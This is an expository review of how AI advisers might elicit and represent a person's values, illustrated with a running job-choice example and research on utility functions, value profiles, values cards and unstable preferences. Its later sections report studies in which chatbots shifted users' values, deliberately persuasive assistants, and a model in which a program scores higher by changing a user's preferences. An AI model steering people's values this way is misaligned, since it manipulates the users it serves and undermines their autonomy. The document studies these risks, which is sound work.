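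Other explanations don't fit a simple weighted sum. Ten participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Two thought dependent children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

A developer can handle some of this without giving up weights. Scoring dependents as 0 for none and 1 for any number represents the first of these views, and a product term like Keeney and Raiffa's can represent the second. A harder case is the participant who compared years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years:

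| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

The person chooses B over A because the years are close and B has a dependent, and chooses C over B for the same reason. But the person chooses A over C because a gap of eight years is not close. No utility function can reproduce these choices, since it would have to rank C above B, B above A and A above C. A system that fits weights to the choices will treat one of them as a mistake, whereas a system that stores the rule can detect the cycle and ask the person about it.

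If-then rules could reproduce all these patterns, but Keswani and colleagues point out that covering every situation might take too many rules to be practical. Ten yes-or-no considerations give 1,024 combinations, and each person would need different rules.

The study was small, and people's explanations may not match how they actually decide. Some participants also confused their own way of deciding with the policy they would recommend. The interviews are good evidence that a plain weighted sum leaves out much of what people say about moral choices. They are weaker evidence against models that combine weights with rules and transformed features, which the researchers did not test on these participants.

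### An incomplete ranking

A profile can also record when Ana can't compare two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a preferential gap, meaning that the person prefers neither option but doesn't find them equally good. Its example is a choice between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a prosperous country without political freedom. The paper cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, which a utility function can only approximate because it ranks every pair of options.

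The simplest way to store an incomplete ranking is a list of comparisons, but 100 job offers would make 4,950 pairs, and the list would give little guidance about a new offer. A more compact method is to keep every set of weights that Ana finds acceptable, and rank one option above another only if it does better with all of them. Suppose she finds two sets equally reasonable:

| | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
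|---|---|---|
| Working from home for half the month | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Moving, with a €1,000 raise | 0.588 | 0.660 |
| Moving | 0.580 | 0.650 |
| Staying | 0.620 | 0.570 |

Working from home beats the other three options with both sets. Moving with the raise beats moving without it, but neither version of moving beats or loses to staying. This is the pattern in Chang's small-improvement argument.

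Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list other compact forms. One gives each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. Moving then ranges from 0.58 to 0.65, and moving with the raise ranges from 0.588 to 0.66. Because these ranges overlap, a system that compares only the ranges cannot identify the raise as an improvement. Another form keeps an option's scores on income, family time and interest separate. If the system ranks one option above another only when it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one, the raise counts as an improvement, but working from home no longer beats moving, because it pays less.

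A third form, the conditional preference network, stores statements such as "if my sister moves back, I'd rather take the new job, and otherwise I'd rather stay". Ana can easily read and correct these statements, but they don't record how strongly she prefers one option. They therefore leave many pairs of options unranked when the options differ in several ways.

The two sets of weights in the table could also mean that Ana has one true set, which the system hasn't identified. In that case, the system can average over them, as before, and recommend moving. But if Ana has no reason to favour either set, the average doesn't represent anything she believes. The profile should therefore record whether it contains two sets because the system lacks information or because Ana has no reason to favour either.

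To use an incomplete ranking, the system removes every option that ranks below another and shows Ana the rest. If working from home is available, the system can recommend it. Otherwise, it can only tell her that moving and staying both remain. A ranking without numbers also can't be combined with probabilities. Ana may prefer moving if the firm lasts and staying if it fails, but those preferences alone don't determine what she should do if the firm has an 80% chance of lasting.

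### A short text

All five of Ana's answers fit into a short paragraph:

> Ana visits her parent often because she enjoys it, and won't live more than three hours away. Income matters to her about as much as these visits, perhaps slightly more. Her closest friends sing in her choir. She would take the new job if her sister moved back home.

She can read this in a few seconds and correct any sentence in it. A full interview transcript, which GATE used as its profile, would keep more detail but be much harder for her to check.

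Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much information about a person's ratings a short text can preserve. They gave a language model some of the person's ratings, such as judgments about whether comments were offensive, and had it describe the values that might explain them. They then trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from that description.

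The second model's loss on a rating was the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the person's actual answer, so better predictions meant lower losses. The information in a profile was the reduction in average loss:

information = loss knowing nothing about the person − loss with the profile

Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 when the model is given the person's earlier ratings, and 0.86 when it is given a description written from those ratings. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.20 and the description by 0.14, so the description keeps 70% of the ratings' usable information. In the study, descriptions by the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% on each of the four large datasets.

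Earlier ratings predicted new ones best, and the descriptions came second. The descriptions were generally more informative than demographics, except in a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was very informative. In a further test, a language model correctly matched two descriptions with the predictions based on them in 80–96% of cases, so editing a description would probably change the predictions in a way the reader expects.

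Sorensen and colleagues did not ask people whether they recognised themselves in the descriptions. The same ratings can have several explanations, and the model may infer the wrong one. In one of the four large datasets, each "person" was a single value, right or duty treated as a separate rater. The results concern short ratings, and a description that predicts these well may still leave out what matters to Ana's decision.

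### Words with numbers behind them

A system can also show a person its numerical profile in words and let them edit it. Modern programs often represent an option's description as a long list of numbers, which mean nothing to a reader. A few choices also can't determine thousands of weights. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, reduce the list to a few dimensions with names:

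1. A language model gives reasons for choosing each option in many pairs.
2. It groups the reasons into dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films.
3. It compares options on each dimension, and the program uses these comparisons to find the combination of numbers that corresponds to it.
4. The program estimates one weight per dimension from the person's choices and corrections.

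In a test with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, each making 20 choices, ten named dimensions predicted choices better than ten random combinations of the same numbers. The difference was 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

Some participants also corrected the program as they went along. After each choice, it showed three inferences, for instance that the person liked emotionally deep films. One group could accept or remove each inference, and another could move it along a five-point scale. The table gives the further change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using the named dimensions alone:

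| How people corrected the program | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or removed inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Moved inferences along a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In all four cases, people preferred the summary that used their corrections, including those who accepted or removed inferences about films, whose corrections did not improve the predictions. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these accuracies with settings tuned after the experiment, while participants judged summaries made with the original settings, so the two results don't concern exactly the same profiles. Still, Ana could like a description of herself that does not improve the system's predictions of her choices.

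### Criteria with ratings

OpenAI's CoVal dataset combines text and numbers more simply, in written criteria with a rating for each. Ana's might look like this:

| Criterion | Rating | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can drop in on my parent during the week | +9 | No | Yes |
| My choir friends live nearby | +6 | No | Yes |
| I can pay off my loan within three years | +7 | Yes | No |
| I have to work night shifts | −10 | No | No |

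An option's score is the sum of the ratings of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible sum, here 22. Moving gets 7/22, or 0.32, and staying gets 15/22, or 0.68. Ana can see why staying scores higher, and can change a rating or add a criterion.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria for a good response to explain why people prefer one chatbot response to another. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 requests, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. They then rated six criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15 criteria per request, some of which conflict. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other.

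In a follow-up with 982 people and new responses to 140 of the requests, individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the average ranking of all participants. The short version did as well as the full one, so a few well-chosen criteria may be enough. But Hitzig and colleagues pooled many people's ratings, so their test doesn't show how well one person's criteria predict that person's choices.

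Ana's table also shares a weakness with all importance ratings, which is that a 7 for paying off the loan doesn't refer to any particular range of outcomes. And each criterion is all or nothing, so a job that would clear the loan in three years and one month gets no credit for it.

### Cards that name what she attends to

The word "family" is too vague to be a useful entry in a profile of someone's values, because people mean different things by it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, and include only the things that matter to that person for their own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might check whether it is open and whether it suits an intimate conversation. Only its suitability for intimate conversation would be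 part of the value.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman write each value on a card with a title and a list. One of Ana's might read:

> **Unplanned time with my parent**
> - Chances to drop in without a reason
> - Conversations that wander because nobody has a train to catch
> - Small signs that my parent is more tired than last month

People rarely describe their values like this without help, so the researchers had GPT-4 interview them. GPT-4 usually starts by asking what the person pays attention to in similar choices. If Ana answers with a slogan like "family comes first", it can ask what good thing the slogan protects. If she can't answer, it can ask about a time when she lived by the value, or about someone she admires for it and what that person would notice. It then checks that the items matter to her for their own sake and writes a card, which she can edit until she is satisfied.

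In their trial with 500 Americans, each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three contentious requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Almost all (97%) arrived at a card, even those who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

The researchers then combined the cards into a moral graph, a network in which an arrow from one value to another means that most participants asked about the pair considered the second wiser in a given context. Participants judged each pair by reading a story, written by GPT-4, about someone who moved from the first value to the second. The second value counted as wiser if it clarified what was important about the first or balanced it with something else. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

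Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. That is encouraging for an exercise with a median length of 15 minutes, but high approval is not surprising because they could edit their cards until they were satisfied. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's stories may have swayed people and that the method might work less well in other cultures. The trial was about how a chatbot should advise somebody else and didn't test whether a card predicts how its owner will act in her own life.

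A moral graph combines many people's values, but Ana could use the same idea to record her own changes of mind. An arrow from "doing my duty as a daughter" to "unplanned time with my parent" would show that she thinks she now better understands why she visits.

Cards alone don't lead to a decision. The new job leaves less room for everything on Ana's card, but the card doesn't show how much pay would make up for that. It also leaves out her loan, which matters to the decision even though she doesn't value repaying it for its own sake. A system would have to store such practical needs separately.

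### Are preferences enough?

Most of these forms describe what Ana prefers, but only some include her reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences cannot fully represent values, because a preference is only an ordering of options. Suppose Ana and a colleague both prefer staying to moving, Ana because she enjoys seeing her parent and the colleague because he dreads change. If their parents then decide to move to the new city, Ana will want to go and her colleague still won't, which couldn't have been predicted from their shared preference for staying.

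Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preferences mix values with habit, addiction and social pressure. Someone who ranks a career above relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to what others expect, and the ranking is the same either way. Economists have proposed correcting preferences for poor information or bad conditions, but someone has to decide what counts as either, and the preferences themselves don't determine that. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that current methods of training language models treat preferences as static and much the same for everyone.

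A defender of utility functions can reply that Ana and her colleague give different weights to the same attributes. If those attributes include time with parents and the amount of change, a system can represent both people and predict that only Ana will move. This answers the example, but somebody had to know which attributes to include. Edelman and colleagues similarly argue that a program eliciting preferences could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so choosing useful ones already requires some theory of what people value.

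The better defence of a utility function is that people can check it and calculate with it. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, Ana can see that income contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the total score for moving, find the weight at which the advice changes, and work out how much worse off a wrong choice would leave her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact. They also accept learning a single score from a person's choices in narrow tasks where the person is willing to trade off their values.

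Text is much harder to check. Edelman and colleagues imagine an AI instructed to be helpful and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The AI could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and the word "helpful" doesn't determine which it should do. No one can prove that a text will never lead to a harmful recommendation, or reliably predict what adding another sentence will do. If Ana's profile contained only "family comes first", one language model might tell her to stay and another might recommend working from home for half the month.

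Their alternative is what they call thick models of value. These restrict what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, but leave its content to the person. For example, a model might accept only things that matter to someone for their own sake, or treat a change of values as an improvement only if it corrects an error or omission. One of their main examples is values cards, but they concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few working systems use them.

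Ana doesn't have to choose between reasons and numbers, because a system can store both and link them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions that suggests how:

1. **Evaluate.** Judge each option separately by each value. Ana's cards and text explain what to look for, and her scores record the results.
2. **Commensurate.** Weigh the values against each other where the person is willing to. Ana might give a weight to interest compared with income, but leave a gap between income and her parent.
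3. **Decide.** Choose using the resulting ranking, even if it is incomplete.

They offer this as a description of how people decide, and haven't tested it as a design for advisers. Ana's profile could link the 0.9 that staying scores on family time to her statement that she enjoys the visits. If she later says she enjoys only the first few each month, the system can use the link to find the score and ask her whether 18 days a month with her parent still deserves a 0.9.

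## Preferences that form or shift during the questioning

The methods described so far mostly treat Ana's answers as reports, perhaps noisy ones, of preferences she already had. But people often form a preference only when somebody asks for one. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. If Ana constructs her preferences as she answers, her profile depends partly on the wording and order of the questions and on what the program says between them.

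### Choosing, pricing and wording

The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described in 1971. They compared bets with a good chance of a modest prize to bets with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so the bet they appeared to prefer depended on which question they were asked.

Ana could do the same with two equally interesting jobs. One pays €50,000 and leaves her 15 days a month with her parent, and the other pays €70,000 and leaves her 6 days. When the program asks her to choose, she takes the first. When it asks what salary would make the second job exactly as good as the first, she says €65,000, which implies that she should prefer the second job at €70,000. If the weight on interest is 0.2, so that the other two weights add up to 0.8, her answers imply

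choice: 0.4w₁ < 0.45w₂, so w₁ < 0.424
salary: 0.3w₁ = 0.45w₂, so w₁ = 0.48

These weights fall on either side of the threshold of about 0.43, so a program that asked her to choose would advise her to stay, and one that asked her to name a salary would advise her to move. One explanation is that a question about money makes people think more about money. A program that treated the contradiction as random error would estimate a weight between the two, which neither answer supports.

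Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that wording can change a choice even when the facts stay the same. People favour a medical treatment more when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. A program could tell Ana that if she moves, she will keep 4 days a month with her parent, or that she will lose 14. Both statements are accurate, but she may react differently.

In a 1995 article on the construction of preference, Slovic brought such findings together and argued that people build preferences from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than revealing a complete ranking they already hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also describe the political scientist John Zaller's version of this idea, that a person holds many considerations about an issue and answers from the ones that come to mind.

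A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose Ana has ten equally strong considerations, six for staying and four for moving. Whenever someone asks her, three come to mind at random and the majority decides her answer. If the question mentions a consideration, that one is always among the three.

| What the question mentions | Chance that Ana says "stay" |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 67% |
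| One reason for staying | 83% |
| One reason for moving | 42% |
| One reason on each side | 63% |

A single accurate remark can therefore reverse her most likely answer, even though her ten considerations remain the same.

Answering a question can also change what a person wants later. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites evidence that people value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected option less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If a program makes Ana choose between invented jobs she has no opinion about, it may give her a preference that she then reports in later answers.

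### The same question on another day

If answers depend on what comes to mind, people should sometimes contradict themselves even when the question stays the same. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two studies, which recruited 30 and 82 people. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. In the second study, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, waiting time, obesity and how many hours they could work after the transplant.

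Every session repeated six pairs of patients, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants were less likely to recognise them. Three pairs were meant to be easy, with more than 90% of participants agreeing on the answer, and three were controversial, with less than 75% agreeing. In the second study, participants gave their own more frequent answer to a pair an average of at least 99% of the time for the easy pairs, but only 86–88% of the time for the controversial ones. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial pairs about 10–18% of the time. Careless clicks probably explain little of this, because participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

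This measure overstates how consistent people are. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76, so they contradict themselves about one time in four. Boerstler and colleagues also found that answers varied more when participants found the choice difficult. Ana's decision is difficult because her two options score almost equally.

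*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, looked for changes in how people decide as well as in their individual answers. It analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions of a similar task. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less that person's models agreed. Random error alone would make the models disagree about equally regardless of the time between sessions, so some participants were probably changing how they decided.

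Some participants considered fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or become tired of reading about eight features per patient. A program should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but both can produce the same choices. Asking people for their reasons might help distinguish the two. The results may also understate the problem, since about two thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed fewer than three sessions.

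### Feedback that may not record a preference

Unstable answers also affect how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce responses that people would rate highly. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these ratings may not record genuine preferences. They sort ratings into four categories:

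- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference, such as a harm rating for a routine greeting.
- A constructed preference reflects whichever considerations were salient at the time, so it is weak evidence of what the person values.
- A measurement artefact results from the question or the rating screen.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and helps predict what the person does.

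The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that on several political issues, many people who answered the same question months apart gave answers that were close to random. Ana should be able to answer "I don't know", because adding that option can change survey results a lot, which suggests that some people answer only because they feel they should.

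Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed two datasets of human ratings. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that inconsistent raters affect the results, but not that they had no preferences. A person may waver over a hard case because there are good reasons on both sides. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one option 75% of the time may have a weak but real preference for it.

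Consistent answers can also mislead, because people may understand the same word differently. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would give the same rating again next week, but the two raters would be answering different questions. If a program asks Ana how important "security" is to her, she may think of a permanent contract while the program records a concern about crime.

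### Helping a preference to form

A preference that Ana forms during an interview can be better than the one she started with. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney patients, four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining their reasons. One came to use the hours a patient could work as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. A program that kept only their first answers would have stored views they no longer held.

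A program can also help people who don't yet know enough to have a preference. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, propose a model of such users called CoPref. It adapts a distinction that economists make between three kinds of product features:

| Kind of feature | What the person needs to form a preference | Example for Ana's new job |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Salary |
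| Experience | Examples to react to | The pace of a working day |
| Credence | An explanation | Shares in the firm or a larger pension contribution |

In CoPref, a user starts with preferences about only a few features. After each message from the program, the user gains a preference about every feature the message addressed in a suitable way. Ana gains no preference if the program asks whether she would rather have shares or a larger pension contribution, but she can form one if it explains how the shares work and when she could sell them. The user then judges the recommendations only by the features they have learned to care about.

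Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People then stated a preference for 85% of the features they had asked to see examples of and 75% of those they had asked to have explained. Participants needed help with different features, so a program can't fix in advance which ones to explain.

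These percentages count any written preference as a success, so a non-attitude would have counted too. Nobody checked whether participants still held the preference a week later or liked the sweater they would have received. The study therefore shows that examples and explanations help people give an answer, but not that the answer reliably reflects what they want.

Saracay and colleagues also built a shopping test, CoShop, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user has a hidden target item. A language model talks with the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the user picks one. The model succeeds only if the user picks the target. None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time with any kind of product.

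Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the user's full preferences at the start, but the user picked the right item only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. The model could evidently search well, so most of the loss came from the conversation and the final report. Some reports omitted or misdescribed features the user needed to recognise the target, and in other cases the user had not learned enough to tell it from similar items. Models often relied on questions (GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine), which works well only for users who already know what they want.

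CoPref leaves out part of what psychologists mean by construction. The hidden target fixes the user's preference on every feature, and the conversation only determines which of these preferences the user becomes aware of. The user never forgets or revises a preference. A model therefore can't push the user towards a preference that doesn't fit the target, and CoShop can't measure whether it would try. Ana may have no such target, and an explanation of the share scheme that dwells on employees who became rich could create a preference instead of revealing one.

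How a program presents an example can also make other possibilities harder to imagine. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten people looked at AI-designed screens for tasks such as planning an event. When the researchers asked what they would change, the participants made 332 requests. But they often said that the polished look had kept them from thinking about changes, and one said that nothing better came to mind after seeing the finished version. If a program shows Ana a complete plan for life in the new city, she may correct its details and never think of asking to work from home. A rough sketch of several arrangements might prompt more ideas.

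### When the questioner shifts the answer

A program may influence people even when its developers tell it not to recommend anything. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports a trial from September 2026 with 200 American adults. The researchers preregistered their questions and methods before collecting the data. Each participant read three real dilemmas that people had posted online. After each one, they wrote advice for the person who had posted it and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma, similar to Ana's, was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in a city that the person and their partner both liked.

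Participants handled the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before advising on the second, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The model's instructions described it as a "thinking partner" that must not promote any values, recommend an action or settle the question. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations and could not reply.

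The questionnaire described people with various values, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each description resembled them. The researchers calculated each person's personal focus as the average rating for openness to change and self-enhancement (independence, pleasure, achievement and power) minus the average rating for conservation and self-transcendence (security, tradition and concern for others). They measured the effect of the conversation as

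shift = (change among those who talked) − (change among those who read)

Personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.37), where d is the shift divided by the spread of people's scores at the start. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, and participants did not report caring much less about other people. After the third dilemma, the differences from the group that read the summary were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

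The trial doesn't show that the conversations changed anybody's decision. Participants were advising strangers, with nothing at stake themselves, and the researchers did not record which option each participant recommended. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift. If their own jobs and families were at stake, people might resist the influence, or they might talk longer and be influenced more.

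Even a brief shift could matter for elicitation, because Ana would be answering questions about her values while it lasted. Questionnaire points can't be converted into weights, but even a small rise in her weight on income could change the advice she gets. She might not notice any influence. Participants who thought more highly of the model did not shift reliably more than the others.

The paper also describes several experiments with deliberately slanted assistants:

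- Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did the attitudes they reported afterwards.
- Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that most people were unaware of such influence and that warnings did not reduce it. An interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.
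- Yue Teng and colleagues instructed a chatbot to change people's moral judgments. Five-minute chats had effects that lasted two weeks, yet participants found this chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can evidently last much longer than the shift in the value trial, though the experiments measured different things. Teng and colleagues found no change after neutral chats, but those chats were unrelated to the moral questions. Their result doesn't contradict the trial, where the model discussed the same dilemma participants had to judge.

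People's reported values can also change without AI. Earlier researchers shifted them by asking people to analyse why they held particular values, and the effects of one 30-minute exercise were still detectable four weeks later. A careful human interviewer who keeps asking Ana why closeness to family matters might make it matter more to her.

### Telling help from steering

Suppose Ana begins an interview leaning towards staying and ends it leaning towards moving. The program may have helped her realise how much she wants absorbing work, or it may have swayed her by talking more about careers than about her parent.

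As a safeguard, the program can warn Ana that its questions may change her answers and let her decide whether to continue. This respects her choice, but the experiments with slanted assistants suggest that a warning won't protect her from influence she doesn't notice. The program can also ask for her approval afterwards, but if it has talked her into caring more about pay, she may approve of the change for that reason.

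Developers can also write balanced prompts that tell the model to cover both sides and recommend neither. The models in the value trial had such instructions, and people's priorities still shifted. It is also unclear what balance would mean. In the earlier calculation, mentioning one reason on each side lowered Ana's chance of saying "stay" from 67% to 63%, because it gave both sides equal attention even though she had more reasons to stay. To avoid this, the program would have to mention reasons in the proportion in which they occur to her, which it can't know before questioning her.

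*Deflecting the Value Compass* recommends measuring people's values before the conversation, asking again after a delay, or using a separate elicitation method. A delay would expose an influence that fades as quickly as the one in the trial, but not one that lasts two weeks. An answer that lasts may equally reflect something Ana has learned. A changed answer is also weak evidence of steering, since someone as variable as the people in the kidney studies would contradict themselves about one time in four on a hard question anyway. Asking several times would help separate a real shift from this variation. A measurement before the conversation gives the program a baseline, but if Ana had no preference at that point, it may record a non-attitude.

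A second questioner can reveal an influence specific to the first. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people's priorities in nearly the same direction, so a second language model might repeat the first one's influence and appear to confirm the result. A friend or a fixed questionnaire would be more independent, though each has its own biases. If the two questioners get different answers, the disagreement doesn't show which one Ana should trust.

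### Models of preferences that a program can change

In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a mathematical model in which a program's actions affect both the world and the person's later preferences. According to *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), the model includes the person's changing mental state, which covers anything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.

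Suppose Ana has the even weights (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) and will stay if the program says nothing. A persuasive conversation would change them to the income-heavy weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), and she would move. The program could also suggest that she work from home for half of each month, if the firm allows it. The utilities are the ones calculated earlier, again assuming that they are comparable between the two sets of weights:

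| What the program does | Judged by the even weights | Judged by the income-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, and Ana stays | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Changes her weights, and Ana moves | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Suggests working from home, and Ana agrees | 0.68 | 0.68 |

If working from home isn't possible, a program that tries to maximise Ana's satisfaction by her final weights can score higher by changing them. She would then rate moving at 0.65, whereas she would rate staying at only 0.62 if the program left her weights unchanged. A program that uses only her initial weights gains nothing by changing them, but it would also disregard any change that came from real insight. The model shows what each choice of weights leads to, but not which of a person's changing values a program should follow.

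Carroll and colleagues also proposed a cautious rule that allows only actions at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. The persuasive conversation fails because moving is worse than staying under the even weights, but the suggestion to work from home passes under both sets. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing in practice, since doing nothing always passes. If the program also had to allow for weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, staying would score 0.77 and working from home 0.68, so the rule would forbid the suggestion to work from home as well.

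Kanwal and Tran accept that a program will influence people and propose limits on how it may do so. One of their five constraints concerns the size of the influence. It compares the person's expected preferences at time t with what they would have been under some baseline, such as a program that intervenes as little as possible:

influence(t) = distance(expected preferences with this program, expected preferences with the baseline)

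The influence at each step must stay below one limit, and the total over the whole interaction below another. Developers would have to choose both limits and the baseline, and estimate preferences they can't observe directly. A small change in preferences can also matter more than a large one. Raising Ana's weight on income from 0.42 to 0.44 reverses the advice, but raising it from 0.45 to 0.60 does not.

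The other four constraints cover different aspects of influence:

- **Inner coherence.** The program should not deepen conflicts between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. It could satisfy this by talking Ana out of one side of a conflict she has good reason to feel.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should still approve of what happened when looking back. As with consent given afterwards, a thoroughly successful manipulation would pass.
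- **Epistemic integrity.** The program should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. A one-sided selection of accurate facts would still pass.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the program is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The constraints can also conflict. If Ana has overestimated the rents in the new city, correcting her may change her preference beyond the limit on influence, even though she needs the correction. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing a program against no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They offer the framework as a starting point and leave the measures and limits for others to specify.

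The last constraint is the easiest to apply to Ana. A program that can't determine whether it has helped or steered her could suggest that she ask for a six-month trial period and sublet her current flat, so that she can come back. But the constraint doesn't specify how much she should pay to keep her options open. If the firm offers €5,000 less for a trial period, the program again needs an estimate of how much she values money.

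## Testing whether a profile fits the person

Nobody has a list of Ana's true weights to compare with her profile. If she formed some of her preferences during the interview, no such list existed beforehand. Researchers therefore compare a profile with something they can observe, or with an imaginary person whose preferences they chose.

| Measure | What takes the place of an answer key |
|---|---|
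| Prediction of held-out choices | Choices Ana has made that the program hasn't seen |
| Accuracy relative to test-retest agreement | The same choices, allowing for how often she repeats her own answers |
| Regret against simulated people | A utility function that the researchers wrote |
| Endorsement | Ana's acceptance of the profile after reflection |
| Later satisfaction | How she feels about the decision once she has lived with it |

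### Predicting choices the program hasn't seen

Suppose Ana compares 30 pairs of invented jobs. The developer holds back six of her answers, and the program builds her profile from the other 24, then predicts the six. Testing the profile on the same 24 answers would prove little, because a program can reproduce answers it has already seen without learning anything that applies to new ones.

The resulting percentage means little without a comparison. If nine out of ten people would turn down a job with a two-hour commute, a program that predicts "no" for everybody is right 90% of the time without using any information about Ana. Su and colleagues gave a language model plenty of material from one-hour interviews, but its predictions were no better than always picking the most common answer.

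Accuracy also depends on how hard the choices are. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of patients' choices between two treatments. It did better when the treatments differed more noticeably, so a researcher could raise the figure by picking easier pairs. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which seems to describe the same study, says the 50 patients were synthetic and based on real patients' choices about cancer care. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say that the accuracy of about 70% was for average choices, in data where people's preferences were alike. They say it is unclear whether language models can predict how individuals differ.

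Even a profile that predicts Ana's choices well may not be a good basis for advice. If she turns down jobs out of a fear of change that she wishes she didn't have, an accurate profile will include that fear, and a system that uses the profile will advise her to stay in her current job.

### Allowing for the person's own inconsistency

Ana won't always repeat her own answers, so it seems unfair to expect a profile to match all of them. Researchers can ask her the same questions two weeks later and divide one percentage by the other:

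relative accuracy = share of her answers the profile predicts / share of her answers she repeats

If a profile correctly predicts 68% of a person's answers, and the person gives the same answers to 80% of the questions when asked again, the profile's relative accuracy is 68/80 = 0.85. The 85% that Park and colleagues reported in 2024 is a ratio of this kind.

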